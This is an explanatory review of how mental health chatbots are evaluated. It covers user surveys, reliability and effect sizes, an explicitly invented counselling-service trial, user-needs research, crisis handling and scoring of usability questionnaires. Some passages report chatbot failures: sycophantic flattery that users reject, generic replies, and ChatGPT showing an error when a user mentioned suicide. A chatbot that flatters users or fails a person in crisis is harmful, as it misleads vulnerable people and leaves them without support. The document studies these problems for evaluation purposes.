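# Human-centred evaluation of AI mental health chatbots: user experience, perceived empathy and clinical relevance

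## What mental health chatbots are and what an evaluation measures

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks with people, by text or speech, about their feelings, symptoms or troubles. Some of these programs deliver exercises from a recognised treatment, most often cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Others offer only conversation. Human-centred evaluation assesses a chatbot against criteria based on users' needs and values, using evidence from users' reports, behaviour and health.

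ELIZA, the earliest example of a mental health chatbot, showed the central difficulty in evaluating these programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the 1960s. It picked a keyword out of a typed sentence and built a question around it, so a user who mentioned their mother was asked to say more about her. ELIZA understood nothing, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that users found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum. Their comfort was real, but it was poor evidence of what the program could do and did not show whether anyone's health improved.

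### Kinds of chatbot

Developers of scripted, or rule-based, chatbots write the replies in advance and arrange them in a decision tree, where what the user types or taps selects the next branch. Woebot, which dates from 2017, worked this way, as did early versions of Wysa and the text-message chatbot Tess. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, write that this design makes chatbots safe and consistent but limits personalisation.

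A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates a new reply each time. Several developers have built therapy chatbots, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot and Slingshot AI's Ash, by adapting LLMs with instructions, additional data and safeguards. Among older products, Wysa is now a hybrid that combines generated text with a fixed framework, while Woebot's maker discontinued the app in 2025. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, interpret Woebot's closure as a sign of regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for more adaptive systems.

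People also discuss their problems with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The line between general-purpose chatbots and therapy products is blurred. On Character.ai, a platform of chatbot personas, a persona called "Licensed CBT Therapist" has reportedly had nearly 20 million chats. Labels also vary. *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* (2026) classifies ChatGPT as a "companion" chatbot, alongside Replika, so two studies that seem to be about different kinds of product may be about the same one.

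The kind of chatbot determines how much an evaluator can know about it. Clinicians can read all of a scripted chatbot's replies before any user sees them. With an LLM they can only read a sample, because the same message may draw a different reply tomorrow and the company may change the model during a study. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao. It recorded the displayed model names and the dates of access, but could not establish exactly which version of each model had replied.

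Findings about scripted chatbots therefore need to be retested before anyone applies them to LLMs. Reviewers also disagree about how well the scripted programs support a therapeutic relationship. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* describes their inflexible dialogue as an obstacle to one, whereas Im and Woo cite studies in which users of Woebot and Wysa reported having one.

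### Who uses them

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI tools for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among adults aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. It was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults.

A survey of 5,119 adults from the same February found lower use, with 10% of US adults using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows an equally steep age gradient, with 20% of adults under 30 and 2% of those aged 65 and over seeking emotional support this way. Question wording probably explains much of the gap between the two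 polls. KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up symptoms or compared treatments. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns, as with a companion, 9% of adults said they had done it, close to Pew's 10%.

Golden and Aboujaoude cite a much higher figure from a 2025 survey, in which 48.7% of respondents used tools like ChatGPT for mental health help. However, all 499 respondents said they had a mental health condition, and the online sample was not random.

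### Three objects of measurement

An evaluator can measure properties of the chatbot, a person's experience of it, or change in the person. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues, 2023), a review of 32 studies, groups outcomes in much the same way, as technical, user experience and clinical.

An evaluation can measure properties of the chatbot itself without any users, including how often it crashes, how accurately it detects an emotion and how safe its replies are. The study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao used 20 simulated-patient scenarios, each a single message in a new conversation, and examined the first complete reply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had simulated users with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities hold whole conversations with the chatbots. Such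 tests expose no patient to a dangerous reply, so they should come before a trial, but they cannot show whether a real person would feel helped.

User experience is how a person perceives using the chatbot, including how easy, useful and pleasant they find it. Perceived empathy is the user's judgement that the chatbot understood and responded to their feelings. Therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on the goals and tasks of their work. Researchers call it digital therapeutic alliance when the user of an app or chatbot reports it.

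Perceived empathy, the user's sense of being understood, is easily confused with expressed empathy, which an outside rater or a classifier identifies in the chatbot's text. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of empathy in patient care, whose raters included clinicians, psychology trainees and people standing in for patients. A trainee can judge whether a reply is warm, but only the person in distress can report whether they felt understood.

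A clinical outcome is a measurable change in health, functioning or quality of life, such as a fall or rise in anxiety symptoms. Measuring satisfaction cannot replace measuring clinical outcomes. In KFF's poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses, but this figure does not show how many felt less anxious or depressed a month later.

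Research fields differ in what they measure. Jabir and colleagues counted 203 measuring instruments, of which 123 measured clinical outcomes, 75 user experience and only 2 technical performance. Their review included only studies that reported health outcomes, which skews the count towards clinical measures. Computational linguistics leans towards technical performance. Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, examined 135 papers from that field, on chatbots and on other tools such as depression detectors, and found that half relied solely on automatic metrics such as accuracy or word overlap with a reference text.

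Few researchers have checked whether user experience and clinical outcomes are related. Only 8 of the 32 studies in Jabir and colleagues' review analysed the two together. Four found that better experience went with better outcomes, three found no association, and one found an association with only some outcomes.

### An invented trial

A hypothetical trial with invented numbers makes the statistics of evaluation easier to follow. A university counselling service wants to know whether to offer an LLM therapy chatbot to students with anxiety. It recruits 200 such students and randomly assigns 100 to the chatbot and 100 to a self-help e-book that teaches similar CBT techniques. The trial lasts eight weeks.

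| Object of measurement | What the service collects | When |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the chatbot | Clinicians' ratings of its replies to test messages, some of them about suicide | Before any student uses it |
| Students' experience | Questionnaires on user experience, perceived empathy and alliance; logs of use | During the eight weeks and at the end |
| Change in the students | The GAD-7, a questionnaire on symptoms of anxiety | At the start and at week eight, in both groups |

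Im and Woo describe two real trials with this design. One compared Tess with an e-book among 75 university students, and the other, in China, compared the chatbot XiaoE with an e-book and with a generic chatbot among 148. Both were shorter, with participants using Tess for two to four weeks and XiaoE for one week.

### Scores, reliability and validity

A questionnaire score combines a set of answers into one number by a fixed rule. On the GAD-7, students rate how often each of seven symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The ratings are added to give a score from 0 to 21, so two students who both score 12 may have quite different symptoms.

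The meaning of a score also depends on everyone answering the same questions in the same form. Some chatbots now administer such questionnaires in conversation. Golden and Aboujaoude warn that an LLM may change how people answer if it rewords or reorders the items. They advise treating scores obtained this way as provisional until studies have compared them with scores from the standard form.

Reliability is the consistency of a score. In the usual mathematical account, each observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between people. Suppose that GAD-7 scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 points and a reliability of 0.8. The variance is the standard deviation squared, or 25. Error accounts for a fifth of that, or 5,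 and its square root is the typical error in one student's score, about 2.2 points. So a student whose score falls from 12 to 10 may be no less anxious than before.

Researchers estimate test-retest reliability by giving the questionnaire twice within a period when they expect no real change. To estimate internal consistency, another form of reliability, they check whether answers to different items rise and fall together, and usually report Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. Asking nearly the same question ten times can easily produce a high alpha, so a high alpha doesn't show that the questions are the right ones.

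A questionnaire is valid if its score reflects what the people using the score take it to reflect. Suppose a counselling service writes its own perceived empathy questionnaire. Its scores should agree with those of an established empathy questionnaire (convergent validity) and differ from ratings of something else, such as how attractive the app looks (discriminant validity). They should also relate to outcomes that empathy ought to influence, perhaps whether students come back after a bad week (criterion validity). If students who like the design tick "it understood me" regardless of what the chatbot wrote, the questionnaire may be reliable but measure how much they like the app. A questionnaire meant to track change must also be responsive, so that its score changes when the person's condition does.

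Human-centred evaluation relies on user experience instruments, but studies seldom cite evidence that these are valid. Jabir and colleagues found that studies cited such evidence for 83 of 123 clinical instruments but only 12 of 75 user experience instruments. A few of the instruments without cited evidence may have support elsewhere, but researchers had created or adapted most of them for the study at hand. Empathy research also lacks validated measures. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated ones, often a single rating that the researchers had devised themselves.

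### Correlation, effect size and randomisation

A correlation coefficient, written r, describes how closely two scores follow a straight-line relationship across people. It runs from −1 (a perfect straight line, with one score falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight line, with both scores rising together). If alliance ratings and improvement in anxiety correlate at 0.3 among the 100 chatbot students, 9% of the variation in improvement (0.3² = 0.09) is associated with alliance. The correlation does not show what causes this association. Alliance may help students recover, students who are recovering may think better of the chatbot, or hopeful students may both rate alliance higher and improve more.

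A standardised effect size expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations, so that readers can compare results from different questionnaires. The most common version, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. In the invented trial, both groups start with an average GAD-7 score of 12. After eight weeks, the chatbot group averages 8.0 and the e-book group 9.5. The standard deviation is 5, so d is 1.5 divided by 5, or 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that about 62% of the chatbot students end up less anxious than the average e-book student.

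That estimate is uncertain. If all 200 students finish, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 points, or from a d of almost zero to nearly 0.6. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 earlier reviews, reports a similar range for chatbots' average short-term effects on depressive symptoms, roughly 0.2 to 0.6, with smaller or inconsistent effects on anxiety.

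The chatbot group's score fell by 4 points, from 12 to 8, while the e-book students' score fell by 2.5 points over the same weeks, a difference of 1.5 points. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do, for example because their exams end. Without the e-book group, the service would have credited the chatbot with the whole 4-point fall.

The comparison is fair because students were randomly assigned to the groups. If they had chosen for themselves, the keener or less anxious students might have picked the chatbot and done better because of those traits. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including unmeasured ones, and the confidence interval accounts for the imbalance that remains by chance. A difference at week eight is therefore evidence that being offered the chatbot rather than the e-book caused it. The comparison becomes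 less reliable if many students drop out, because the students who remain in each group may no longer be comparable.

The choice of comparison group also limits what a trial can show. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that a waiting-list comparison cannot separate the effect of treatment from the effects of attention and expecting to improve. An e-book is a stricter comparison because its readers also have something to do and some reason for hope, though they still know they did not get the chatbot.

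The trial randomly assigned which students received the chatbot, so it can support a causal claim about the chatbot. The link between alliance and recovery is still a correlation, because whether students felt understood by the chatbot was not randomised.

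## Finding out what users need and turning it into criteria

The counselling service in the invented trial will measure anxiety with the GAD-7, but it still has to decide what else a good chatbot should do for its students. A human-centred evaluator first asks students what they need, then turns their answers into criteria, and then chooses instruments. The service could instead have a computer score the chatbot's wording, which requires no students, or copy the questionnaires from an earlier study.

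### Why start from users

Scores that compare wording are easy to compute, and computational linguists rely on them heavily. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many words and short word sequences in a reply also occur in a reference reply. Suppose a student writes that she has failed an exam, and the reference reply is "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful." The reply "I'm so sorry, that sounds really trivial" shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores well. "Failing after months of work must hurt" shares none and scores zero, though most students would rather receive it.

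Perplexity can be calculated without a reference reply. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a measure of a model's confidence. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text, so a stock phrase of sympathy can score very well even when it doesn't fit the person's problem.

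*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared BLEU and similar scores with people's ratings of chatbot replies. In Twitter conversations, the best score, a version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs, correlated with the ratings at 0.36. In technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no score had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The ratings of two groups of human judges correlated with each other at about 0.95. The scores are flawed because they compare a reply with one reference when many different replies would do, and this remains true for chatbots less primitive than those of 2016.

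Some developers now have an LLM rate the replies. For *Beyond Empathy* (2025), clinically trained experts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 500 cases on the same four-part rubric. Their rankings correlated at 0.605 overall and at 0.441 on safety and boundaries, the lowest of the four parts. This is a clear improvement on BLEU. However, both judged the text as outsiders, so their agreement cannot show whether the replies helped anyone.

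A second reason to start from users is that people can stop using a chatbot that does not serve them. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, cite research showing that people use self-directed digital mental health programs far less in everyday life than in trials. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, describe Help4Mood, a virtual agent for people with depression. Most participants used it irregularly and some found it repetitive, while regular users improved substantially. The regular users may have differed from the others in ways that helped them recover, but a program has little chance of helping most people if they use it irregularly.

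Needs also vary from person to person. Li and Huang (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, used an LLM to help classify posts about chatbots from six social media platforms. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism wrote very positively about chatbots, often because of practical help, while posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more negative. A post's sentiment is weak evidence of benefit, but the pattern is a good reason not to assume that one set of criteria, or one average score, will suit everybody.

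### What evaluators have measured so far

In *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, Gong, Wen and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate these chatbots. They searched three databases in May and June 2024, found 613 records and kept 132 studies. Of these, 126 used questionnaires or other quantitative methods, and 43 used qualitative methods such as interviews. Only 16 of the 132 studies had experts among their participants. So most evaluators ask users something, but they usually use questions that someone else wrote for another purpose.

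The reviewers counted 125 scales and retained 109, all with documented reliability and validity. Researchers in the United States developed 67 of these and researchers in Europe 30, while Singapore, China and Japan together accounted for four. Most have not been culturally adapted, so a score that is valid for American students may mean something else for Nigerian students. About half of the scales (54) have ten items or fewer, which makes them easier for tired or distressed people to complete but limits the detail they can collect.

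Most samples were small. Of the 126 quantitative studies, 87 (69%) had fewer than 100 participants and only four had more than 1,000. The average was 533 because a few samples were very large, including one of 36,070 people. In the invented trial, 200 students were just enough to distinguish the 1.5-point difference in anxiety from zero. If the trial had included only 100, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.5 to 3.5 points, and the service could not have told whether the chatbot had done better than the e-book.

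Trials were also short. Among the 19 articles that reported how long people used the chatbot, two to four weeks was the most common period. A few studies ran much longer, including a 14-week European trial of the ChatPal chatbot and some six-month interventions. Two weeks is very little time for a questionnaire like the GAD-7, which asks about the past two weeks, so the final score would cover the first days of use as well as the last.

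Gong and colleagues also report weak links between automated metrics and users' well-being, though this is their judgement of the literature and not a correlation calculated across studies. They argue that software can count turns, measure politeness or estimate the emotional intensity of a sentence, but that researchers still need people to assess something as broad as a therapeutic alliance. Few of the studies that used LLMs as judges had checked them against experts.

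The review left out papers that explored design principles without evaluating a chatbot, so it probably undercounts research on what users need. It also excluded studies of people with severe mental illness, substance use disorders or neurodevelopmental conditions, whose needs may differ most from the average user's.

### When people want what does not help them

A clinician might object that users are poor judges of what is good for them. Someone with health anxiety may want reassurance many times a day, and the reassurance may keep the anxiety going. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions, who liked being able to reject a chatbot's advice and ask for something else. The researchers call this an illusion of control, because a distressed person may steer away from the subject a therapist would stay with. Asking a chatbot to dissect every anxious thought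 can also draw a person further into those thoughts.

The objection is right about momentary preferences, but needs and values are different. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people around the world who had used LLM chatbots for mental health support. One of them, Ashwini, was overwhelmed by work, and ChatGPT kept giving her productivity tips when she needed rest. Each tip might have scored high for relevance, but her need only became clear when someone asked her to look back on the whole episode.

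People also say they value qualities that go against their immediate comfort. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents rated the importance of seven qualities from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations had the highest average, at 4.46. Respectful pushback averaged 4.21, and emotional warmth came last at 3.99.

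Song and colleagues propose a standard that goes beyond preference, which they call therapeutic alignment. Under this standard, a chatbot should embody values that support a distressed person's healing and wider well-being. These values come from psychotherapy research and include accepting the person unconditionally, agreeing on what to expect, sharing an explanation of the distress and encouraging actions that improve health. Varadarajan and colleagues would also assess whether a conversation supports the user's broader goals and relationships with other people.

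The idea is useful for choosing criteria, but Song and colleagues offer no way to score it, and schools of therapy differ over which values matter most. Humanistic therapists, for example, put more weight on acceptance than CBT therapists do. The idea also doesn't fully answer the clinician's concern, because people who say they value honesty may still give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, and some sincerely held values conflict with health. Evaluators should therefore base much of what they measure on users' needs, but they should also measure symptoms and test safety whether or not users ask for this.

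### Ways of asking

Interviews are the most common qualitative method in Gong and colleagues' review. Fifteen minutes can be enough to get reactions to a particular feature, while an interview about someone's experience of therapy usually takes 30 to 60 minutes and sometimes two hours. People tend to reveal more when asked about particular events than when asked for their opinions. Song and colleagues, for example, asked people to recall a time when ChatGPT had surprised them. Researchers learn from the answers why someone turned to a chatbot, what happened and what they did next.

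Interviewees cannot report problems they have not noticed. None of Purohit and Heuer's 20 interviewees mentioned false information from a chatbot, and they said little about privacy. The researchers doubt that the chatbots were free of mistakes and think users may not have recognised them. An evaluator therefore has to add criteria for accuracy and data protection even if no user suggests them. Purohit and Heuer recruited only current users. The counselling service should also try to interview students who gave up on a chatbot, or never wanted one, since they may know most about its faults.

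**Focus groups** typically last 90 to 120 minutes. Participants respond to each other, so the evaluator hears where they disagree and how they describe their troubles. Gong and colleagues consider the method particularly useful with adolescents and in community settings. It is much less suitable for subjects people are ashamed of. Two of Song and colleagues' interviewees had turned to ChatGPT about erectile dysfunction and thoughts of revenge, which few students would raise in a focus group.

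**Co-design** goes further by having users help make the product, for instance by rewriting sample replies or sketching what should happen in an emergency. This produces concrete proposals that an evaluator can test. Purohit and Heuer came close to this when they asked interviewees how they would redesign chatbots. People wanted shorter replies, a brief symptom questionnaire before any advice, and control over what the chatbot remembers. One said that a doctor would start with a questionnaire, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind".

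Such proposals can contradict each other. One interviewee wanted ChatGPT to tell her therapist what she was really thinking, so that the therapist would know sooner. Another had told ChatGPT things that he deliberately kept from his therapist. A feature that automatically shared conversations would help the first interviewee but drive the second away. Co-design reveals this conflict, but somebody still has to resolve it, in this case probably by letting each student decide whether to share. People who volunteer for design workshops may also be unusually keen on technology.

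**Analysis of app reviews** uses comments that people have written in app stores. *Perceived benefits and limitations of a generative AI chatbot for mental health* (Zaia, Huthwaite and Mathieson, 2025) summarises an analysis of Wysa reviews. Users praised the app's low cost and accessibility, but complained of generic or irrelevant replies when it misunderstood their situation. Reviews are plentiful, and no interviewer has influenced them. But the evaluator usually knows nothing about the writer's health, cannot ask follow-up questions and hears nothing from people who deleted the app without leaving a review.

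Posts on social media have similar weaknesses, and Varadarajan and colleagues' study gives some idea of their size. The researchers collected 3.3 million Reddit posts, used software to find 2,008 that mentioned both AI and severe distress, and closely read 230 of those to draw up a list of 27 themes. Trained readers often disagreed about which theme a passage belonged to, with agreement of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers turned the themes into survey questions, they found a reason for using AI that was missing from the Reddit themes: 27.7% of respondents had not thought their problem serious enough for professional help. People with that view may have little reason to post about it.

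The counselling service could sensibly follow the same sequence, from open-ended material to a survey. Fifteen interviews could reveal that some students fear being judged, but estimating how many would take a survey of a few hundred. Diaries, with a short entry each day for a week or two, can add details that interviewees have forgotten.

### What users have said

Users value being able to say things to a chatbot that they would not say to a person. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees, Gabriel, explained that he could delete the conversation and start again if he ever felt judged. Zaia and colleagues interviewed eight users of a Character.AI persona called "Psychologist" and found people giving it orders they would have been embarrassed to give a therapist, such as not to ask a certain question again. Several of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees worried about being a burden. One man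 supporting his father through cancer talked to ChatGPT every day to avoid adding his own anxiety to his father's troubles.

Varadarajan and colleagues' survey suggests that such reasons are common. Among respondents, 62.4% gave not wanting to burden or worry someone as a reason, and 53.0% gave fear of judgement or misunderstanding. Fewer said professional help was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%). The survey offered more reasons like the first two than reasons to do with access, which may have skewed the result. But 71.3% of respondents were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so lack of access cannot be the whole explanation. An evaluator who assumes chatbots are only a stopgap for people on waiting lists would overlook what many users want from them.

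Waiting lists matter in some places. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees had been told to expect a wait of four months or more. Others used chatbots to work through escalating anxiety in manageable steps, to write at their own pace or to have company when they were lonely.

Users complained mostly about replies that did not fit them. Jiho, a South Korean interviewee, told Song and colleagues that ChatGPT was like "a person in California", helpful but out of touch with his culture. Umar, from Nigeria, said it recommended therapists when people around him would have suggested prayer. Mina found its Korean stilted. Some of these interviewees were using Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, and the language problems have probably eased since. The cultural mismatch may be harder to fix, but it was sometimes welcome. Mina, who is bisexual, found ChatGPT more accepting than her parents.

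In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 81.2% of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those said that an AI should not respond that way. Respondents who received such replies more often also reported more bad outcomes, such as feeling worse afterwards. Respondents rejected flattery and excessive agreement (sycophancy) more firmly than any other behaviour in the survey. Clichéd advice can still help, however. Aditi, another of Song and colleagues' interviewees, was glad of the advice to "relax and watch a movie" despite knowing it was banal. Whether a reply is too generic depends on what the person needed at the time, which is hard for an outside rater to see.

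The studies differ most over crises. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees considered chatbots unsuitable for emergencies and trauma, for socially complicated problems, and for the kind of relationship in which a therapist gradually comes to understand a client. All of them had previous experience of therapy, which shaped these views, and they were often imagining a crisis rather than recalling one. One woman said that if she were actively suicidal she would phone her doctor.

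Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed a group in which 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year and 56.9% often or very often used AI to get through moments of intense distress. Respondents ranked six possible replies to a message from someone thinking about suicide. The favourite reply acknowledged the person's feelings and then showed standard crisis resources. Respondents were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

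The researchers combined the rankings into a score from −3 to 3, where positive values indicate a preference for crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation. The average was 1.30 among people without recent suicidal thoughts, 0.54 among those who had had them and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The people most likely to need human help were the least inclined to want the chatbot to refer them to it. If the counselling service designed its crisis procedure around the average student's wishes, it could easily fail students at risk, but letting those students opt out of human help would be no better.

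Some had practical reasons for their reluctance. About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) had turned to AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent was caring for her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, and had nobody to look after him if she went into hospital. Giving her a telephone number would not solve that problem. Offering no helpful response is worse. Dayo told Song and colleagues that when she mentioned suicide, ChatGPT displayed an error instead of a reply, and she felt alone.

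A chatbot's referral does not necessarily lead to help. Most of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents (89.1%) had received a suggestion from an AI to seek professional or crisis support, and almost all of them approved of it. But people who received such suggestions more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). These findings rely on people's recollections in a single survey, and those with supportive friends may have been more likely to be told to contact someone they knew. Even so, they are reason enough for evaluators to check whether users reached help after a referral, as well as whether the chatbot made one.

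### From needs to criteria

A list of needs is still too vague to test. In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) drew eight guidelines from 43 publications, such as being transparent and having meaningful conversations, and applied them to Woebot. They found transparency and empathy difficult to assess. Woebot's maker had published a lot about the product, but much of it was deep in the company's materials, where few users would find it. An auditor could use these facts to justify either passing or failing Woebot on transparency. A criterion such as "at least nine in ten students can say, after a week of use, who is able to read their conversations" would be easier to judge.

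Each need therefore requires a criterion (what should be true if the chatbot meets the need), a measure (what the evaluator will observe) and a failure sign (a result the evaluator has agreed in advance to count against the chatbot). Suppose that interviews and a survey at the university identify three main needs. The numbers below, like the trial, are invented.

| Need | Criterion | Measure | Failure sign |
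|---|---|---|---|
| Not being judged | Students can tell the chatbot about things they are ashamed of | At weeks two and eight, students say whether they held anything back from the chatbot, and why | More than 10% held something back because of how the chatbot had replied |
| Being challenged when wrong | The chatbot disputes mistaken or harmful beliefs respectfully, gives a reason, and leaves sound beliefs alone | Before the trial, clinicians rate its replies to 40 test messages, 20 with a mistaken belief and 20 with a sound one | It goes along with more than two of the mistaken beliefs, or disputes more than two of the sound ones |
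| Reaching a human in a crisis | A student in danger gets through to a person they are willing to talk to | Before the trial, staff run simulated crises at different times of day; during it, they follow up every real one | Any simulated crisis ends without an offer of human contact, or any student who accepts the offer reaches nobody |

The first two needs can conflict. A chatbot could avoid seeming to judge anyone by agreeing with everything, but it would fail the second criterion. The test for that criterion includes sound beliefs because a chatbot could otherwise pass by contradicting everyone. The wording of the criteria separates the two needs, since a chatbot can dispute a belief without looking down on the person who holds it. If the students who had a belief challenged are also the ones who start holding things back, the service will know that the manner of the challenge is at fault.

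The first measure relies on students' reports, because only they know what they held back. Asking what they held back, and why, prompts them to recall something specific, whereas asking "Was the chatbot non-judgemental?" encourages them to say yes out of politeness. Because the question is new, the service should compare the answers with what students say in interviews.

Crises need a different approach because they are rare. Perhaps two or three of the 100 students using the chatbot will have one in eight weeks, far too few to show that the procedure is safe, so most of the evidence has to come from simulations. But even if the chatbot handles 20 simulated crises without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The service would need about 300 simulations without a failure to lower that limit to 1%, and the simulations would have to resemble how students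 really express despair.

Students should help set the limit for the first need, since they can best say how much holding back is tolerable. Clinicians should have the final say on the other two, given what Varadarajan and colleagues found about the wishes of people at risk. The service should write down all the limits before the trial begins, or it will be tempted to excuse a disappointing result. It should also repeat the test messages and simulations whenever the company updates the model. Two of Song and colleagues' interviewees noticed that ChatGPT's manner had changed after what they took to be an update, and the change frightened one of them, who had come to depend on it for affection.

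## Measuring usability and user experience

Usability, one part of user experience, is how easily people can do what they want with a product. The counselling service in the invented trial should measure both, because students who find a chatbot confusing or tiresome won't keep using it for its CBT exercises. Most of the standard questionnaires come from research on software with screens and menus.

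| Instrument | What people answer | Score | Developed for | Choose it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | 10 statements on ease of use | 0 to 100 | Computer systems in general | Compare a chatbot with other products |
| Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) | 16 statements on personality, understanding, replies and ease of use | 0 to 100 | Chatbots | Rate the conversation as well as the app |
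| User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) | 26 pairs of opposite words | Six scores, each −3 to 3 | Interactive products, mostly software with screens | Compare two versions of a design |
| User Engagement Scale, short form | 12 statements on absorption, usability, appearance and reward | 1 to 5 | Online shopping at first, then other digital products | Find out whether people become absorbed |
| Acceptability ratings | Statements on liking, trust and helpfulness, which vary by study | Varies | Health treatments and programs | Find out whether people accept the chatbot as a form of help |

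### Scoring the System Usability Scale

John Brooke developed the SUS in 1986. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the evaluator subtracts 1 from each odd answer and subtracts each even answer from 5. Every item then gives 0 to 4 points, with more points for a better opinion. Suppose one student fills in the form like this:

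| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 3 | 2 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
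| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |

The odd items give 14 points and the even items 15. Multiplying the total of 29 by 2.5 gives a score of 72.5.

The chatbot's score of 72.5 on the System Usability Scale (SUS) is somewhat above average. MeasuringU, a user research company, found an average of 68 across 500 products, and *SUStisfied?*, an article in UXPA's magazine for usability professionals, puts a score of 70 at about the 56th percentile. If product averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 12.5, the usual benchmark, about 64% of products score below 72.5. The score is not a percentage, so it does not mean that 72.5% of students were satisfied or that the chatbot is better than 72.5% of products. A student who answers 3, the midpoint, to every question produces a score of 50, which would put a product in the bottom tenth.

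The benchmark describes average scores for products, so the service should compare it with the average of its students' scores. If the students' scores have a standard deviation of about 14, an average of 72.5 from 100 students has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 75. With only ten students, the interval would be about 62 to 83, and the service could not tell whether the chatbot was better or worse than average.

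Health apps have much the same average, except for fitness apps. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, collected 117 scores for 114 apps and found an average of 76.6. Of these scores, 66 were for fitness apps and averaged 83.3, but most of those came from one paper that had picked popular apps. Without fitness apps, the average was 68.05. A group of 25 apps for managing health problems, including depression, averaged 71.3, so the student's 72.5 would be close to average for that group. The true averages may be lower, since researchers are more likely to publish good scores.

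### Questionnaires made for conversation

Some SUS statements are awkward to apply to a chatbot. Students rate how well a system's functions fit together, for example, but a chatbot may have only one function. The SUS also has no statement about whether the chatbot understood what the student typed.

The CUQ has eight favourable and eight unfavourable statements, including "The chatbot understood me well" and "The chatbot seemed too robotic". To score it, the evaluator subtracts 8 from the total for the odd-numbered items and subtracts the total for the even-numbered items from 40. The evaluator then adds the two results and converts the sum, which is out of 64, to a score out of 100. In the worked example in Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire*, the odd-numbered items total 34 and the even-numbered items total 15. The two results are 26 and 25, and their sum of 51 out of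 64 converts to a score of 79.7.

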